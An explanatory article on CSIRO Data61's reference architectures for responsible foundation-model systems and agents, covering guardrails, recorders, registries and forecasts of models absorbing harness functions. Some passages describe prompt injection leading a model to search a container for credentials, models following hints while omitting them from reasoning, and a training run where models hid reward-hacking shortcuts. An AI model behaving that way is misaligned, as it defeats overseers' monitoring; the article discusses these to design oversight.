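# The reference architecture for responsible foundation-model systems and agents by Zhenchang Xing and colleagues at CSIRO's Data61

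## What is the reference architecture, and what problem was it meant to solve?

The reference architecture for responsible foundation-model systems and agents is a pair of linked design templates published in 2023 and 2024 by researchers at Data61, the digital research arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The system architecture covers software that runs on a foundation model. The agent architecture covers agents, which use a foundation model to break a goal into tasks and carry them out with tools or other agents. Both include safety and accountability measures in the software around the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs and a recorder that keeps evidence for later review, so that the system does not rely on the model alone to behave well.

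Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are large AI models that are trained on broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. Responsible AI means building and running AI so that it meets requirements such as safety, privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability.

The remaining terms come from software engineering. A software system's architecture is how it is divided into parts and how those parts relate. A reference architecture is a reusable template for a whole class of systems. Websites, for example, often follow the three-tier design, which has a part that runs in the browser, a part on a server that applies the business rules, and a database. An online shop and a library catalogue can both follow it without sharing any code, and an engineer who joins either project knows roughly where to look for things. A pattern is smaller in scope. It is a reusable solution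 to one recurring design problem, with known benefits and drawbacks. For instance, the adapter pattern adds a component that translates between two others whose interfaces do not match, but engineers then have to maintain the extra component. A quality attribute is a property other than function by which engineers judge a system, such as security or modifiability (how easily they can change it).

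The agent paper, *Towards Responsible Generative AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), classifies its reference architecture as "industry-crosscutting, classical, facilitation". That means it applies across industries, generalises from existing agents, and is meant to guide designers rather than set a standard that products must comply with.

### Authors and publication

Qinghua Lu, who led Data61's responsible AI science team when the first paper came out, is first author and contact for both papers. The system paper's other authors are, in order, Liming Zhu, Xiwei Xu, Zhenchang Xing and Jon Whittle. The agent paper adds Stefan Harrer between Xing and Whittle, so Xing is fourth author on both. CSIRO lists Xing as a Senior Principal Research Scientist and science leader of SE4AI, its team for software engineering for AI. His background is in software engineering. According to *Zhenchang Xing*,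 a fellowship profile from the Technical University of Munich, he received his doctorate from the University of Alberta in 2008 and held posts in Singapore and at the Australian National University before he joined Data61 in March 2022.

The system paper has had three titles. The group first posted it in April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Lu's *Towards Responsible AI in the Era of ChatGPT* (2023), a plain-language summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, uses the wording of the original title. The group later changed "ChatGPT" to "Generative AI", and the journal version kept that change as *Toward Responsible AI in the Era of Generative AI* (2024) (*IEEE Software*, volume 41, issue 6, pages 91 to 100). In July 2024 the group revised the preprint again and removed the main title, leaving only the subtitle about a reference architecture for foundation-model-based systems.

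The group posted the agent paper, *Towards Responsible Generative AI*, in November 2023. It appeared in June 2024 on pages 119 to 126 of the companion proceedings of the IEEE's International Conference on Software Architecture (ICSA), which are separate from the proceedings of the main research track.

### The gap between principles and software

By 2023 governments, companies and professional bodies had published many lists of ethical principles for AI. The Data61 group complained that these gave developers little help in building systems. A developer told that an AI system must be accountable still doesn't know which component to write, what data to store, or whose approval an action needs. Technical remedies existed, but most worked on the model itself, and they covered only some of the principles, such as privacy and fairness, that can be expressed mathematically. An engineer can add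 calibrated noise during training so that the model reveals little about any one person in the data, or can compare error rates between groups and correct for the difference, but can't make a model accountable with adjustments of this kind.

Suppose a company's chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice. To find out why, an investigator needs the customer's words, the documents the system looked up, the model version running that day, and the settings of any filter that let the answer through. Most of this information lies outside the model and is lost unless someone planned to store it.

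Foundation models made the problem harder because, according to Lu, they are opaque and change fast. A company that rents a model from a large provider usually cannot inspect its weights or training data, and the provider may replace the model within months. The company does control its own software around the model, so the authors aimed their guidance at the whole system, which they divided into supply chain, system and operation layers.

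The group wrote a second template because agents add another difficulty. Someone using a chatbot steers it with a new prompt at each step, but someone using Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, supplies a high-level goal and leaves the steps to the software. Lu and colleagues point out that responsibility for what an agent does may then be shared among its owner, the provider of the model, and the providers of every outside tool or agent it called. Dividing that responsibility requires a record that links each action to the component that took it. The user's instructions need checking as well as the agent's outputs, because a harmful goal can lead to a long series of actions before any person looks at it.

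### Absorption

The second problem is that the boundaries a template sets between components may shift as foundation models improve. The group expected the models to "absorb" functions that separate components then performed, so an architect who fixed the boundaries too firmly would have to redesign the system each time a better model came out. The group forecast these changes in stages to show designers which boundaries were likely to move.

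In the stage they considered current in 2023, AI models work alongside conventional software. Each model does a narrow job, such as recognising faces or scoring loan applications, while ordinary code runs the user interface, stores the data and handles communication between components.

In the next stage a foundation model takes over that traffic and becomes a connector. Software architects distinguish components, which compute or store things, from connectors, which carry the interactions between components. In *A Taxonomy of Foundation Model based Systems* (2023), a companion paper, the group describes four services that a connector can provide and a foundation model could take on. An insurer's claims system will serve as an illustration:

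- Communication is the transfer of data between components. The model picks the details of an accident out of a customer's email and passes them to the claims database.
- Coordination is the organising of their separate computations. The model works out that a claim needs a damage estimate from photographs, reads the descriptions of the available image models, and assigns the task to the one that fits.
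- Conversion lets components with different data formats work together. The model rewrites a garage's free-text invoice into the fields that the payment system accepts.
- Facilitation makes the interactions run better. The model might send routine claims down a fast, cheap route and keep the expensive checks for doubtful ones.

Early in this stage, developers still need prompt engineering, which means wording instructions carefully to get good answers. Lu expected the model to absorb this work too, until prompt engineering "eventually disappears".

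The authors left two possibilities open for the last stage. One is a chain of foundation models for language, images and sound that pass results to each other, with only a few other components around them. Their example is Socratic Models, a Google project that joins such models through text. The other is a single very large model, trained on many kinds of sensor data, that does everything itself and needs no external components, not even for prompts. For this they cite PaLM-E, a Google model that handles language, images and the control of robots.

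The first version of the paper dated the two later stages only as "soon" and "future". The 2024 version gives 5 years and 10 years, which makes the forecast easier to check.

The two problems are in tension. The group addresses the first by putting responsible-AI measures in the software around the model, but hardly any of that software will remain if the single-model future arrives as described. To handle moving boundaries, the group designs for adaptability and modifiability, using adapters and similar patterns that let engineers easily remove a part once a model has taken over its work. That helps with a part whose only purpose is to make the system more capable. It is less clear that engineers should remove a recorder or a filter because the model has become good enough to do without it.

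### The forecast in late 2026

Coding agents offer the best test so far, because they are heavily used and many have source code that researchers can read. Engineers now call everything in an agent except the model its harness. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. They describe all eleven using the same seven subsystems around the model: the main loop, the link to the model, tools, memory, safety controls, the coordination of sub-agents, and extensions. In some agents one of these is minimal, and one agent deliberately omits sub-agents. Nine of the eleven support skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads when needed. Eight support the Model Context Protocol, a common interface to outside tools and data.

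According to *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), Anthropic's documentation similarly describes Claude Code as the harness and the model as what is inside it. The Data61 group, including Xing, starts its later architecture for agent skills from the same view. In *Harnessing Agent Skills*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute an agent's behaviour to prompts, retrieval, memory, workflows and tools as well as to the model's weights.

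All this fits the connector stage well, though not perfectly, and it came sooner than the five years the 2024 version allowed. The forecast had the foundation model connecting small AI models as well as ordinary software, whereas a coding agent mostly works through shell commands and file editors. Coding agents also do not represent every kind of AI system. The ten-year date for the last stage is 2034, so it is too early to judge that part of the forecast.

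Models have, however, already taken over some functions, and step-by-step prompting is the best-documented case. In 2022 researchers found that language models solved harder problems when prompted to reason in steps, and developers wrote such instructions into their software. AI companies have since trained "reasoning models" that work through intermediate steps unprompted. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested how much the instruction still helped. They asked eight models 198 doctoral-level science questions, 25 times for each wording of the prompt, and compared "think step by step" with a request to answer directly. The step-by-step instruction raised the average scores of the five non-reasoning models by between 4.4% (not statistically significant) and 13.5%. Two of the three reasoning models gained about 3% and the third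 lost 3.3%, and their answers took 20 to 80% longer.

Vendors' advice has moved the same way. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* tells developers to avoid such prompts because the models already reason internally. In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* went further, warning that old prompts often spell out the process in too much detail because earlier models needed more help. Prompt engineering has lost one of its main techniques, but OpenAI still asks developers to state the outcome they want and the criteria for success, and the spread of skill files means that people are writing a good deal of new instruction text.

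The management of an agent's working memory is a second case, though the evidence comes from a company describing its own products. A model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared that limit, so engineers added code that cleared the text and started afresh. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, and the code had become "dead weight". Anthropic also let models summarise their own past work during BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however much room it had for this, while Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup. McAteer's *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (2026) extends the trend into a general claim that models will keep taking over the harness's functions, engineers will keep deleting the code this makes redundant, and what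 remains will serve human attention. This is an essayist's extrapolation, but it is very close to what the Data61 group predicted in 2023.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) does not clearly support the idea that strong models have absorbed what larger harnesses provide. The study ran seven models on real software-repair tasks in two full products, Claude Code and OpenCode, and in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a single tool and no memory management. Across four of the models, on 447 tasks, Claude Code beat the minimal harness by an average of 0.2 percentage points, well within the margin of error. On the 45 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 with the minimal harness and between 36 and 38 with the others. But the smallest model did no worse with the minimal harness either, and if strong models had absorbed what the larger harnesses provide, one would expect weaker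 models to do worse without them. The larger harnesses may never have added much to success on tasks like these. Liu and Han measured pass rates and cost, so their result has no bearing on permissions or records, the parts that matter most to the Data61 templates.

Those parts have stayed outside the model, for a reason that does not weaken as models improve. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design in which code written by the model ran in the same container as the passwords and access tokens. An attacker who planted instructions in text the model read only had to persuade it to look around the container. The engineers could have narrowed what each token allowed, but that would have meant assuming there were things the model could not do with a limited token, and they expected such assumptions to fail as Claude improved. Instead, they moved the tokens to a place that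 the model's code cannot reach. In this case, the prospect of a more capable model was a reason to put more structure around it. Anthropic also advises developers to give actions that are hard to reverse their own dedicated tools, so that the harness can stop and ask the user first. Even this boundary is shifting somewhat. In one mode of Claude Code, a second copy of Claude reads each shell command and judges whether it is safe, though Anthropic recommends this mode only where users already trust the general direction of the task.

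## How does the 2023 system architecture build responsible AI into a design?

The system architecture consists of seven design decisions, each with its options and their drawbacks, and a diagram that arranges the system's components in three layers. The supply chain layer covers how parts are built or bought, the system layer is the software that people use, and the operation layer monitors that software while it runs. Many of the components are patterns that the Data61 group collected from its own projects and from a review of academic and industry literature. A designer's choice on one of the seven decisions often determines which patterns the system needs.

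Lu's group applied the 2024 version to a chatbot that helps scientists assess AI risks. A scientist describes an AI project on a web page and asks questions about it. GPT-4, an external model from OpenAI, writes the answers.

### Where the model comes from

An organisation can use another company's model unchanged, customise it, or train its own. The 2023 version divided these choices into seven options based on the kind of data the provider trained the model on and how the customer adapted it. The 2024 version keeps only the three broad choices.

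Using an external model unchanged is the cheapest option. The organisation pays per request, needs no training team, and may well get a more accurate model than it could train itself, but it gives up control. The provider trained the model for general use, perhaps on biased or personal data, and the organisation has few ways to check. *A Taxonomy of Foundation Model based Systems* adds that the organisation may not know whether the provider will reuse its clients' data.

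Customising usually means fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples from the organisation's own field. Retraining every parameter of a model the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion, is extremely expensive. A method called LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. It reportedly cuts the number of parameters to train by a factor of 10,000 and the use of graphics processors by a factor of three. Fine-tuning improves accuracy in the organisation's field, but the organisation still has no control over the original training data and process. Fine-tuning is also specific to the underlying model, so a team that switches models has to repeat it.

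The authors call a model that an organisation trains from scratch a "sovereign" foundation model, and in 2023 they rated it the best option for complete control and responsible AI. It is also by far the most expensive option, and their taxonomy cites the £100 million that the British government announced as start-up funding for its own models. An organisation that chooses its own training data can leave out private records, but it still has to know how to train a safe and accurate model, which the authors acknowledge may take considerable expertise and time. A small team could easily end up with a worse system than one built on an external model with strict checks around it.

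The chatbot team chose the cheaper option of leaving GPT-4 unchanged and using retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a document store for passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt. The store holds a database of hand-labelled AI incidents, a bank of questions for assessing AI risk, and the group's catalogue of responsible-AI patterns. The team was also discussing whether to fine-tune a model for more accurate answers.

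### How to divide the work

A designer also has to choose between one very large model and a chain of models that each handle one kind of data, such as text, images or sound. When a better image model comes out, engineers can swap it into a chain without replacing the rest, but they have to learn the strengths and limits of every model. A single large model may perform better because it has learned from many kinds of data together. But few companies sell such models, so a customer may find it hard to switch suppliers. Xing and colleagues recommend neither option over the other and advise teams to experiment.

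The number of agents is a separate choice, because several agents can run on the same model. The chatbot uses one instance of GPT-4 to answer questions and another to summarise documents that users share. For simple tasks, such as answering common questions, one agent is enough. Extra agents have to exchange messages, which takes time, costs money and makes the design more complex.

The group gives more thought to how designers should divide responsibilities, meaning the things each component must do, know or decide. The authors advise designers to split large components along the lines of a model's capabilities, so that when a model becomes good enough to take over one function, engineers can remove one small part and leave the rest alone. Two patterns in the system layer, the microkernel and the adapter, support this. A microkernel is a small, stable core with replaceable parts plugged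 into it. An adapter helps when, for example, a language model takes over the work of a scheduling component. The other components will keep sending data in the old format, and the adapter turns that data into text the model can use. The authors warn that a model may also take over only half of a component's work, which is harder to plan for. Small components also need more communication, and they may make the whole system harder to understand and therefore harder to maintain, although easier maintenance was the reason for splitting it.

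The 2024 version adds a decision about how the system learns what a user wants. It can passively wait for a request, or it can also proactively infer the user's goals from context. The taxonomy lists screen recordings, mouse clicks, typing, eye tracking and notes on documents as sources of context. Proactive systems reduce the prompt writing users have to do, but they collect much more personal data and can still infer the wrong goals. This decision replaces one from 2023 about prompt patterns, which are standard ways of wording a prompt, such as including a few worked examples. The change fits the authors' forecast that prompt engineering would disappear.

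### Checking the answers

The system can send the model's answer straight to the user or have a verifier check it first. Sending it straight is faster and cheaper, and the authors suggest doing so, with periodic checks, where efficiency matters most. They recommend a verifier where a wrong or irresponsible answer would do serious harm. The 2023 version also has an AI mode switcher, which controls when the system changes from automatic answers to verified ones. A bank's system could use it to answer questions about opening hours directly and hold anything that looks like investment advice for checking.

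A verifier can approve, reject or correct an answer. In the chatbot, a human expert reviews and edits the answers that GPT-4 generates. According to the taxonomy, human review can give more accurate and responsible answers than automated checks, but it is slow and expensive, and reviewers have their own biases. In Lu's summary, users can also review the answers themselves, which costs the operator nothing but works only if they know enough to spot mistakes.

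An AI verifier can be another model or a program that compares the answer with trusted knowledge. Gaps and biases in that knowledge lead to wrong verdicts, and the verifier may be unable to explain them. The taxonomy also includes smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that apply fixed rules nobody can secretly alter, though blockchains are expensive and slow. A hybrid verifier combines several of these methods and is more work to build and run.

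The authors describe these trade-offs but do not measure how many bad answers each kind of verifier catches. That matters most for large services. An expert can read a research tool's answers, but a service that handles millions of questions a day would have to leave most of the checking to an AI verifier. In the 2024 version, this verifier can be a foundation model. If it is a second copy of the model that wrote the answer, it is likely to miss some of the same errors.

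### Showing the working

The last of the seven decisions is whether to show users how the system reached its answer ("think aloud") or not ("think silently"). The chatbot uses the "think aloud" option. Showing the process can build trust, but it may reveal prompts and checking methods that a company regards as trade secrets, so some companies will show only part of it.

The paper's examples of displayed working are using a prompt pattern and checking an answer. Ordinary software can log these steps as they happen, and users can trust the display as much as they trust the log. The model's own written reasoning is less dependable. Users will naturally read a reasoning model's intermediate steps as an explanation of its answer, but that explanation is true only if it is faithful, meaning it reflects the factors that produced the answer.

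Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested this on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. He gave them 498 multiple-choice questions with planted hints, such as unauthorised information about the answer or a professor's supposed opinion. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Earlier research found a rate of only 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

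Users often see even less, because many products show the answer and hide the reasoning. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them the reasoning mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not, and in another 11.8% neither did. These figures are rough because Young counted a mention whenever a keyword such as "professor" or "source" appeared, and longer reasoning is more likely to contain one by accident.

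These tests may also make reasoning look less faithful than it is on harder work. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out, whereas a long risk analysis may depend on the intermediate steps.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less faithful. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to get a high score without doing the task as intended. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of shortcuts that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the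 start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the rate at which shortcuts were mentioned stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

This was one small run, not part of any production model, and even at the end the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. But anyone judging the model by its written reasoning would have concluded that shortcuts had become much rarer, when they had become more common.

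A similar accident could happen with the 2024 architecture. Its guardrails can monitor a model's reasoning during a task, and its supply chain layer includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its responses. If a team used problems flagged by the guardrails as training feedback, the model might learn to leave the flagged words out of its reasoning and continue the behaviour. The team can avoid this by checking the reasoning for problems but not using it as training feedback. Google cites the original accident to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

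### The three layers

The supply chain layer records where a system's parts came from, mainly in the AIBOM registry. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) lists models, tools and other components, much as a manufacturer's bill of materials lists the parts in a product. Each registry entry describes a component's suppliers and can include measurements of how responsibly the component behaves, or credentials that a buyer can verify. In the 2024 version, the foundation model may also refuse to call a tool that has no entry. A designer would do better to put that check in ordinary code, so that it still works if someone tricks the model.

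The co-versioning registry records which versions of a model, its fine-tuned variants and their training and test data belong together. If a fine-tuned model starts to give biased answers after an update, an investigator can find the exact dataset used for that version and the original model it came from.

The system layer contains the foundation model, the user interface, the data stores and any agents or outside tools. Prompt refusal rejects requests that are harmful or outside the system's purpose. The chatbot, for instance, rejects questions unrelated to responsible AI. Xing and colleagues also want providers to offer access through APIs, so the model stays on the provider's servers and customers send it requests over a network. The provider can then limit how people use the model and make it harder for them to alter it or remove its restrictions. However, customers can't inspect the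 model either, which is one of the problems the architecture is supposed to manage.

The operation layer does its work while the system runs. Its verifier judges whether something meets the requirements, and its guardrails act on that judgement. The 2024 version places guardrails at three stages. Suppose a hospital researcher asks a system of this kind about a project and pastes in some patient notes:

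- Before the model sees the prompt, a guardrail can remove the patients' names or reject a question that is out of scope.
- During the task, guardrails watch the model's reasoning, the documents it retrieves, the tools it calls and the result of each step.
- Before the researcher sees the answer, a guardrail checks its content and its format.

The authors want guardrails to learn during operation, to handle images and sound as well as text, and to be easy to interpret and customise. Some of these goals conflict. A guardrail that keeps learning may treat the same prompt differently a month later, which makes its decisions harder to explain.

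The continuous risk assessor measures AI risk throughout the system's operation, which suggests that it covers more than a guardrail does. Its measurements would show a slow rise in suspicious requests, for example, even if each request looked harmless on its own. In the paper's example, however, the assessor examines a single prompt and may change or reject it, which an input guardrail can also do. Two teams that followed the architecture could therefore divide the work between the assessor and the guardrails quite differently.

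Run-time logging, which the 2024 version calls AgentOps, stores the inputs, outputs and intermediate data of every component, with times and locations, as evidence. This can conflict with privacy. If the log stores the hospital researcher's prompt before the guardrail removes the names, the names stay in the log. The authors leave designers to decide what to record and whether to keep it in ordinary cloud storage or in a blockchain log that nobody can change.

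The chatbot had many of these parts but not all. It had prompt refusal, retrieval, visible working, several agents, a human verifier and a black box recorder that captured every conversation. Its AIBOM registry was still being built. The authors mapped the chatbot's architecture to their own and concluded that the reference architecture was "complete and usable".

### Changes between 2023 and 2024

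Two components from the 2023 version are missing from the 2024 one. The incentive registry recorded rewards for responsible behaviour by an AI system. The standardised reporter told regulators and users how developers had designed and built the system. Removing the reporter weakens accountability more, because it informed people outside the organisation. Standardised reporting still appears in the group's January 2024 taxonomy, so the group did not abandon the idea. AgentOps also shares its records with "relevant stakeholders", but a run-time log does not replace a report on how developers chose and tested the parts.

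The revision's main additions are the staged guardrails and AgentOps. Both shift the focus towards the middle of a task, and they probably reflect the group's work on agents in late 2023. The revision uses the term "agents" where the 2023 version used "bot team", and its description of the risk assessor refers to misuse of "the agent", although the paper is about foundation-model systems in general. The 2023 version had a "black box" that recorded critical data in an unalterable ledger such as a blockchain. The revision keeps records for every component but also allows ordinary cloud storage, which is cheaper and easier to tamper with.

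### Would any independent check remain?

The authors expect foundation models to absorb most of the components in all three layers. Taken literally, this includes the verifier, guardrails, log and registries. A single model would then write the answers, check them and produce the only record of how it reached them.

The 2023 version forecast a future in which a single model would need no external components. In the 2024 revision, that future design "may include" responsible-AI components such as continuous risk assessment. A risk assessor would not replace the other checks, however. It could report that something was going wrong, but an investigator would still need records to find out why.

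If a model takes over a summarising agent's work, users can still judge the quality of the summaries. But checks are useful partly because they are separate from the model. A better model makes fewer mistakes for a verifier to catch, but those that remain are often ones the model did not detect. A model also cannot confirm that a supplier's credentials are genuine without outside information. If the model takes over the log, the evidence about its conduct becomes its own written account. In Google's training run, the model's account became less complete as shortcuts became more common.

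Designers therefore need a rule for which components to keep outside the model. One possibility is to keep those that people rely on for evidence about the model. In the group's chatbot, a stronger model could then replace the retrieval software and the summarising agent, but the recorder and the human expert would stay.

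## How does the agent architecture work, and what did its evaluation show?

The chatbot in the system paper only wrote answers, and an expert could correct them before anyone relied on them. An agent acts on its conclusions. It may infer a goal the user never typed, call tools that other companies run, and create new tools or agents, so several organisations may share responsibility for one mistake.

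Lu and colleagues also found that earlier descriptions of agents gave designers too little to work from. Some concentrated on a single part of an agent, such as the memory of the MemGPT system. Two broad surveys from 2023 named an agent's main functions but not the software components behind them or how those components relate. Neither survey explained its method, so both might have missed important studies.

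### How the group built the template

The group followed the six steps that Galster and Avgeriou set out in *Empirically-grounded Reference Architectures* (2011). The steps are to choose the type of architecture, choose a strategy, collect data, build the template, mark where individual systems may differ, and evaluate the result.

Most of the data came from a systematic literature review. The group searched for papers on foundation models and agents, followed references to find more, and screened them for quality, which left 57 studies from universities and industry. The group also drew on two of its own projects, an agent for scientific discovery and a responsible-AI assistant, mainly for the parts of the template on context and responsible AI.

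### From a request to a plan

An invented example shows how the parts fit together. The manager of a small firm gives an office agent a self-employed electrician's invoice for £640 and types "pay this". The invoice shows the electrician's name, home address and bank account number.

The template's interaction engineering part works out what the manager wants. As in the system architecture, the designer chooses between a passive goal creator, which waits for the manager's request, and a proactive one, which might offer to pay the invoice as soon as the manager opens it. The user confirms the goal before the agent continues, which is especially useful when the agent has guessed it. A persona creator sets the agent's role and limits, for example that it may pay existing suppliers up to £1,000. A prompt generator then writes the model's instructions from a standard template, so that other software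 can read the replies more easily.

The agent's short-term memory is the text that the model can take in at once. It holds the agent's settings, recent events and the state of the current task. When the group wrote the paper, the latest GPT-4 could take in about 300 pages. Long-term memory is stored outside the model and holds the full history of events and knowledge from past work. The model can use this material only after the agent retrieves it and copies it into short-term memory. In the example, the agent retrieves the purchase order for the electrical work and the electrician's earlier invoices.

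Next the agent makes a plan. A single-path planner produces one sequence of steps: compare the invoice with the order, check the bank account, pay, and file the receipt. A multi-path planner considers several options at each step, such as paying now, waiting for the due date, or asking the electrician about an unexpected charge. Either planner can ask the model for the whole plan at once or query it again at every step. Querying at every step takes more calls but lets the agent change the plan if a check fails. The two kinds of planner can be hard to tell apart. Lu and colleagues discuss self-consistency, which asks a model several times and keeps the most common answer, alongside single-path planning, but give a version of it as an example of multi-path planning.

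Before the agent acts on its plan, the plan can be criticised by the agent itself (self-reflection), another agent or model (cross-reflection), or a person (human reflection).

### Carrying out the plan

The execution engine runs the plan and monitors its progress. If the agent lacks a tool it needs, a selector searches a registry, a marketplace or the web, and a ranker compares the candidates. The agent can also generate a new tool from a written description. The group expected people to earn money by hiring out specialised agents through such marketplaces.

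An agent can be a coordinator, which mostly hands tasks to others, or a worker, which carries them out. The template offers three ways for agents to cooperate:

- In voting-based cooperation, agents give their opinions and settle the matter by a vote.
- In role-based cooperation, each agent has its own job. One might match the invoice to the order while another approves the payment. The group counts auctions, in which agents bid for a task, as a special case.
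- In debate-based cooperation, agents respond to each other's feedback until they agree.

Role-based cooperation resembles the accounting rule that whoever enters a payment should not also approve it, although two agents running on the same model are less independent than two employees.

### The responsible-AI plugins

The responsible-AI measures are plugins that a designer can add to the other parts. Guardrails, the most developed of these, sit between the model and everything else. They can use a store of rules, small specialised models or another foundation model to make decisions. The template has five types of guardrail, which differ in what they check.

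| Guardrail | What it checks | In the invoice example | What the recorder keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The user's request | Replaces the electrician's name, address and account number with placeholders before the text goes to an outside model | The original text and the cleaned text |
| Retrieval | Documents the agent looks up | Allows the purchase order and past invoices, but blocks a payroll file that the search also found | The search, its results and the blocked file |
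| Intermediate | Each step of the work | Stops the payment if the amount differs from the order, and sends the manager a fixed warning instead | Both amounts and the decision |
| Execution | What the agent sends to tools and gets back | Permits payments to existing suppliers, forbids changes to their bank details, and checks the bank's confirmation | The exact instruction and the reply |
| Output | The model's answer | Removes the full account number from the message to the manager | The message before and after the change |

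The input guardrail removes the account number the agent needs to pay the electrician. Lu and colleagues recommend removing personal data before it reaches the model but do not discuss how to restore it. A designer could keep the real number outside the model and have ordinary code insert it when the agent calls the payment tool. That only works if the guardrail replaces the data reversibly.

The template also includes multimodal guardrails, which check images, sound and other media. If the manager had sent a photograph of the invoice, a text-only guardrail would have missed the electrician's address.

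The output guardrail acts on the final message, which is too late to stop a payment. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) cites research arguing that checks before an action are often safer because some harms are irreversible. It adds that filters alone usually cannot make an agent safe if it has broad access to tools. In the example, a payment tool that accepts only known accounts would protect the firm more than a model that inspects every request. Guardrails also make mistakes, and according to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), most work by rules of thumb and "rarely guarantee safety", even though companies now use several layers of them.

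The black box recorder keeps the same kind of evidence as the run-time log in the system architecture. If the electrician complains three weeks later that the money went to the wrong account, an investigator could use the record to find out whether the wrong account number came from the invoice, an old document, the model or the payment tool.

Logging again conflicts with privacy, because the electrician's details stay in the log, and a blockchain-based log would make them very hard to delete. One solution is to store personal data separately, where it can be deleted, and put only a digital fingerprint of it in the permanent log.

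The continuous risk assessor looks for trends that individual checks miss, such as the share of payments going to new accounts doubling within a month.

The explainer shows people what the agent can and can't do, why it produced its outputs, and any ethical or legal implications. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that explanations are hard to verify, though the record helps with some. The manager can use it to check a statement that the invoice matched the order, but not a statement that the model considered the supplier trustworthy.

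The AIBOM registry serves the same purpose as in the system architecture but also covers other agents. Before the office agent uses an outside agent to read scanned invoices, it can look up who made that agent and reject it if the origin is doubtful. When several fine-tuned versions of a model are in service at once, the co-versioning registry helps an investigator find out which one handled the invoice.

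*Responsible Generative AI* (Lu, 2024), a plain-language summary from February, also lists a human or AI verifier among the plugins. The April version of the paper does not describe a verifier, although human reflection and the intermediate guardrails perform some of the same functions.

### Choosing the models

An agent's designer can choose between an external, a fine-tuned and a sovereign model, as with any other foundation-model system. The agent paper adds N-version programming, in which an agent uses several different models to make its reasoning more reliable. If two models read different amounts on the invoice, the agent can detect that at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the amount is right, since models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistakes.

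### The mapping to MetaGPT and HuggingGPT

The group evaluated the template by looking for its components in two existing agents, MetaGPT and HuggingGPT. *MetaGPT* (2023), by Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, introduced a system that imitates a software company. Five agents act as product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and tester, and they exchange structured documents through a shared message pool. *HuggingGPT* (2023), by Shen, Song and colleagues, introduced a system in which ChatGPT splits a request into tasks and assigns each one to a suitable model from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models.

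The group's comparison has 17 rows, one for each component. MetaGPT has an entry in 15 of them and HuggingGPT in 11. Both have a dialogue interface, a passive goal creator, short-term memory and a single-path planner, among other parts. The responsible-AI plugins did less well:

| Plugin | MetaGPT | HuggingGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Constraints on each role | None |
| Black box recorder | None | Workflow logs and chat history |
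| Explainer | Thoughts and outputs on screen | Summary of the logs |
| Continuous risk assessor | Not in the comparison | Not in the comparison |
| AIBOM registry | Not in the comparison | Not in the comparison |
| Co-versioning registry | Not in the comparison | Not in the comparison |

Lu and colleagues write that both agents have incorporated responsible-AI patterns "including guardrails, black box recorder, explainer". In their table, both agents have an explainer, but only one has guardrails and only one has a black box recorder, so the table supports the statement only if it describes the two agents together.

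Even these matches are loose. The template defines a guardrail as a layer between the model and other components, but MetaGPT's constraints are part of the profile that defines how each agent plays its role. Hong and colleagues call them "constraint prompts", and in an experimental extension the agents rewrite their own constraints before each project, using feedback from earlier ones. The office agent's £1,000 limit would be a weak guardrail if the agent could edit it.

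The comparison also gives HuggingGPT a recorder. Shen and colleagues put the chat history into the prompt so the model can keep track of files the user mentioned, and they use the workflow logs to write a summary for the user. They do not describe keeping either as evidence, with times and locations, as the template requires. Hong and colleagues report that MetaGPT also shows its activity in logs, but the comparison gives it no recorder.

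HuggingGPT would have been a good system on which to try the AIBOM registry, because it runs models uploaded by many different people. It picks out the models that suit the task and ranks them by number of downloads, which Shen and colleagues treat as a rough sign of quality. The agent cannot tell from a download count who made a model or what data was used to train it.

### What a mapping can show

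Lu and colleagues conclude that the architecture is "complete and usable" because they could map both agents onto it. This is a reasonable argument, since Galster and Avgeriou recommend mapping widely used systems onto a template as one way to evaluate it. They cite a web browser template that its designers built from two browsers and tested on two others, and they accept that test as evidence of completeness. They also consider evaluation "less critical" for a template drawn from existing systems, since its parts should already have been shown to work. The agent template is meant to guide designers, so it can include parts that a particular agent lacks. Lu and colleagues also presented it as a short paper in a 15-minute slot, which left little room for a large evaluation.

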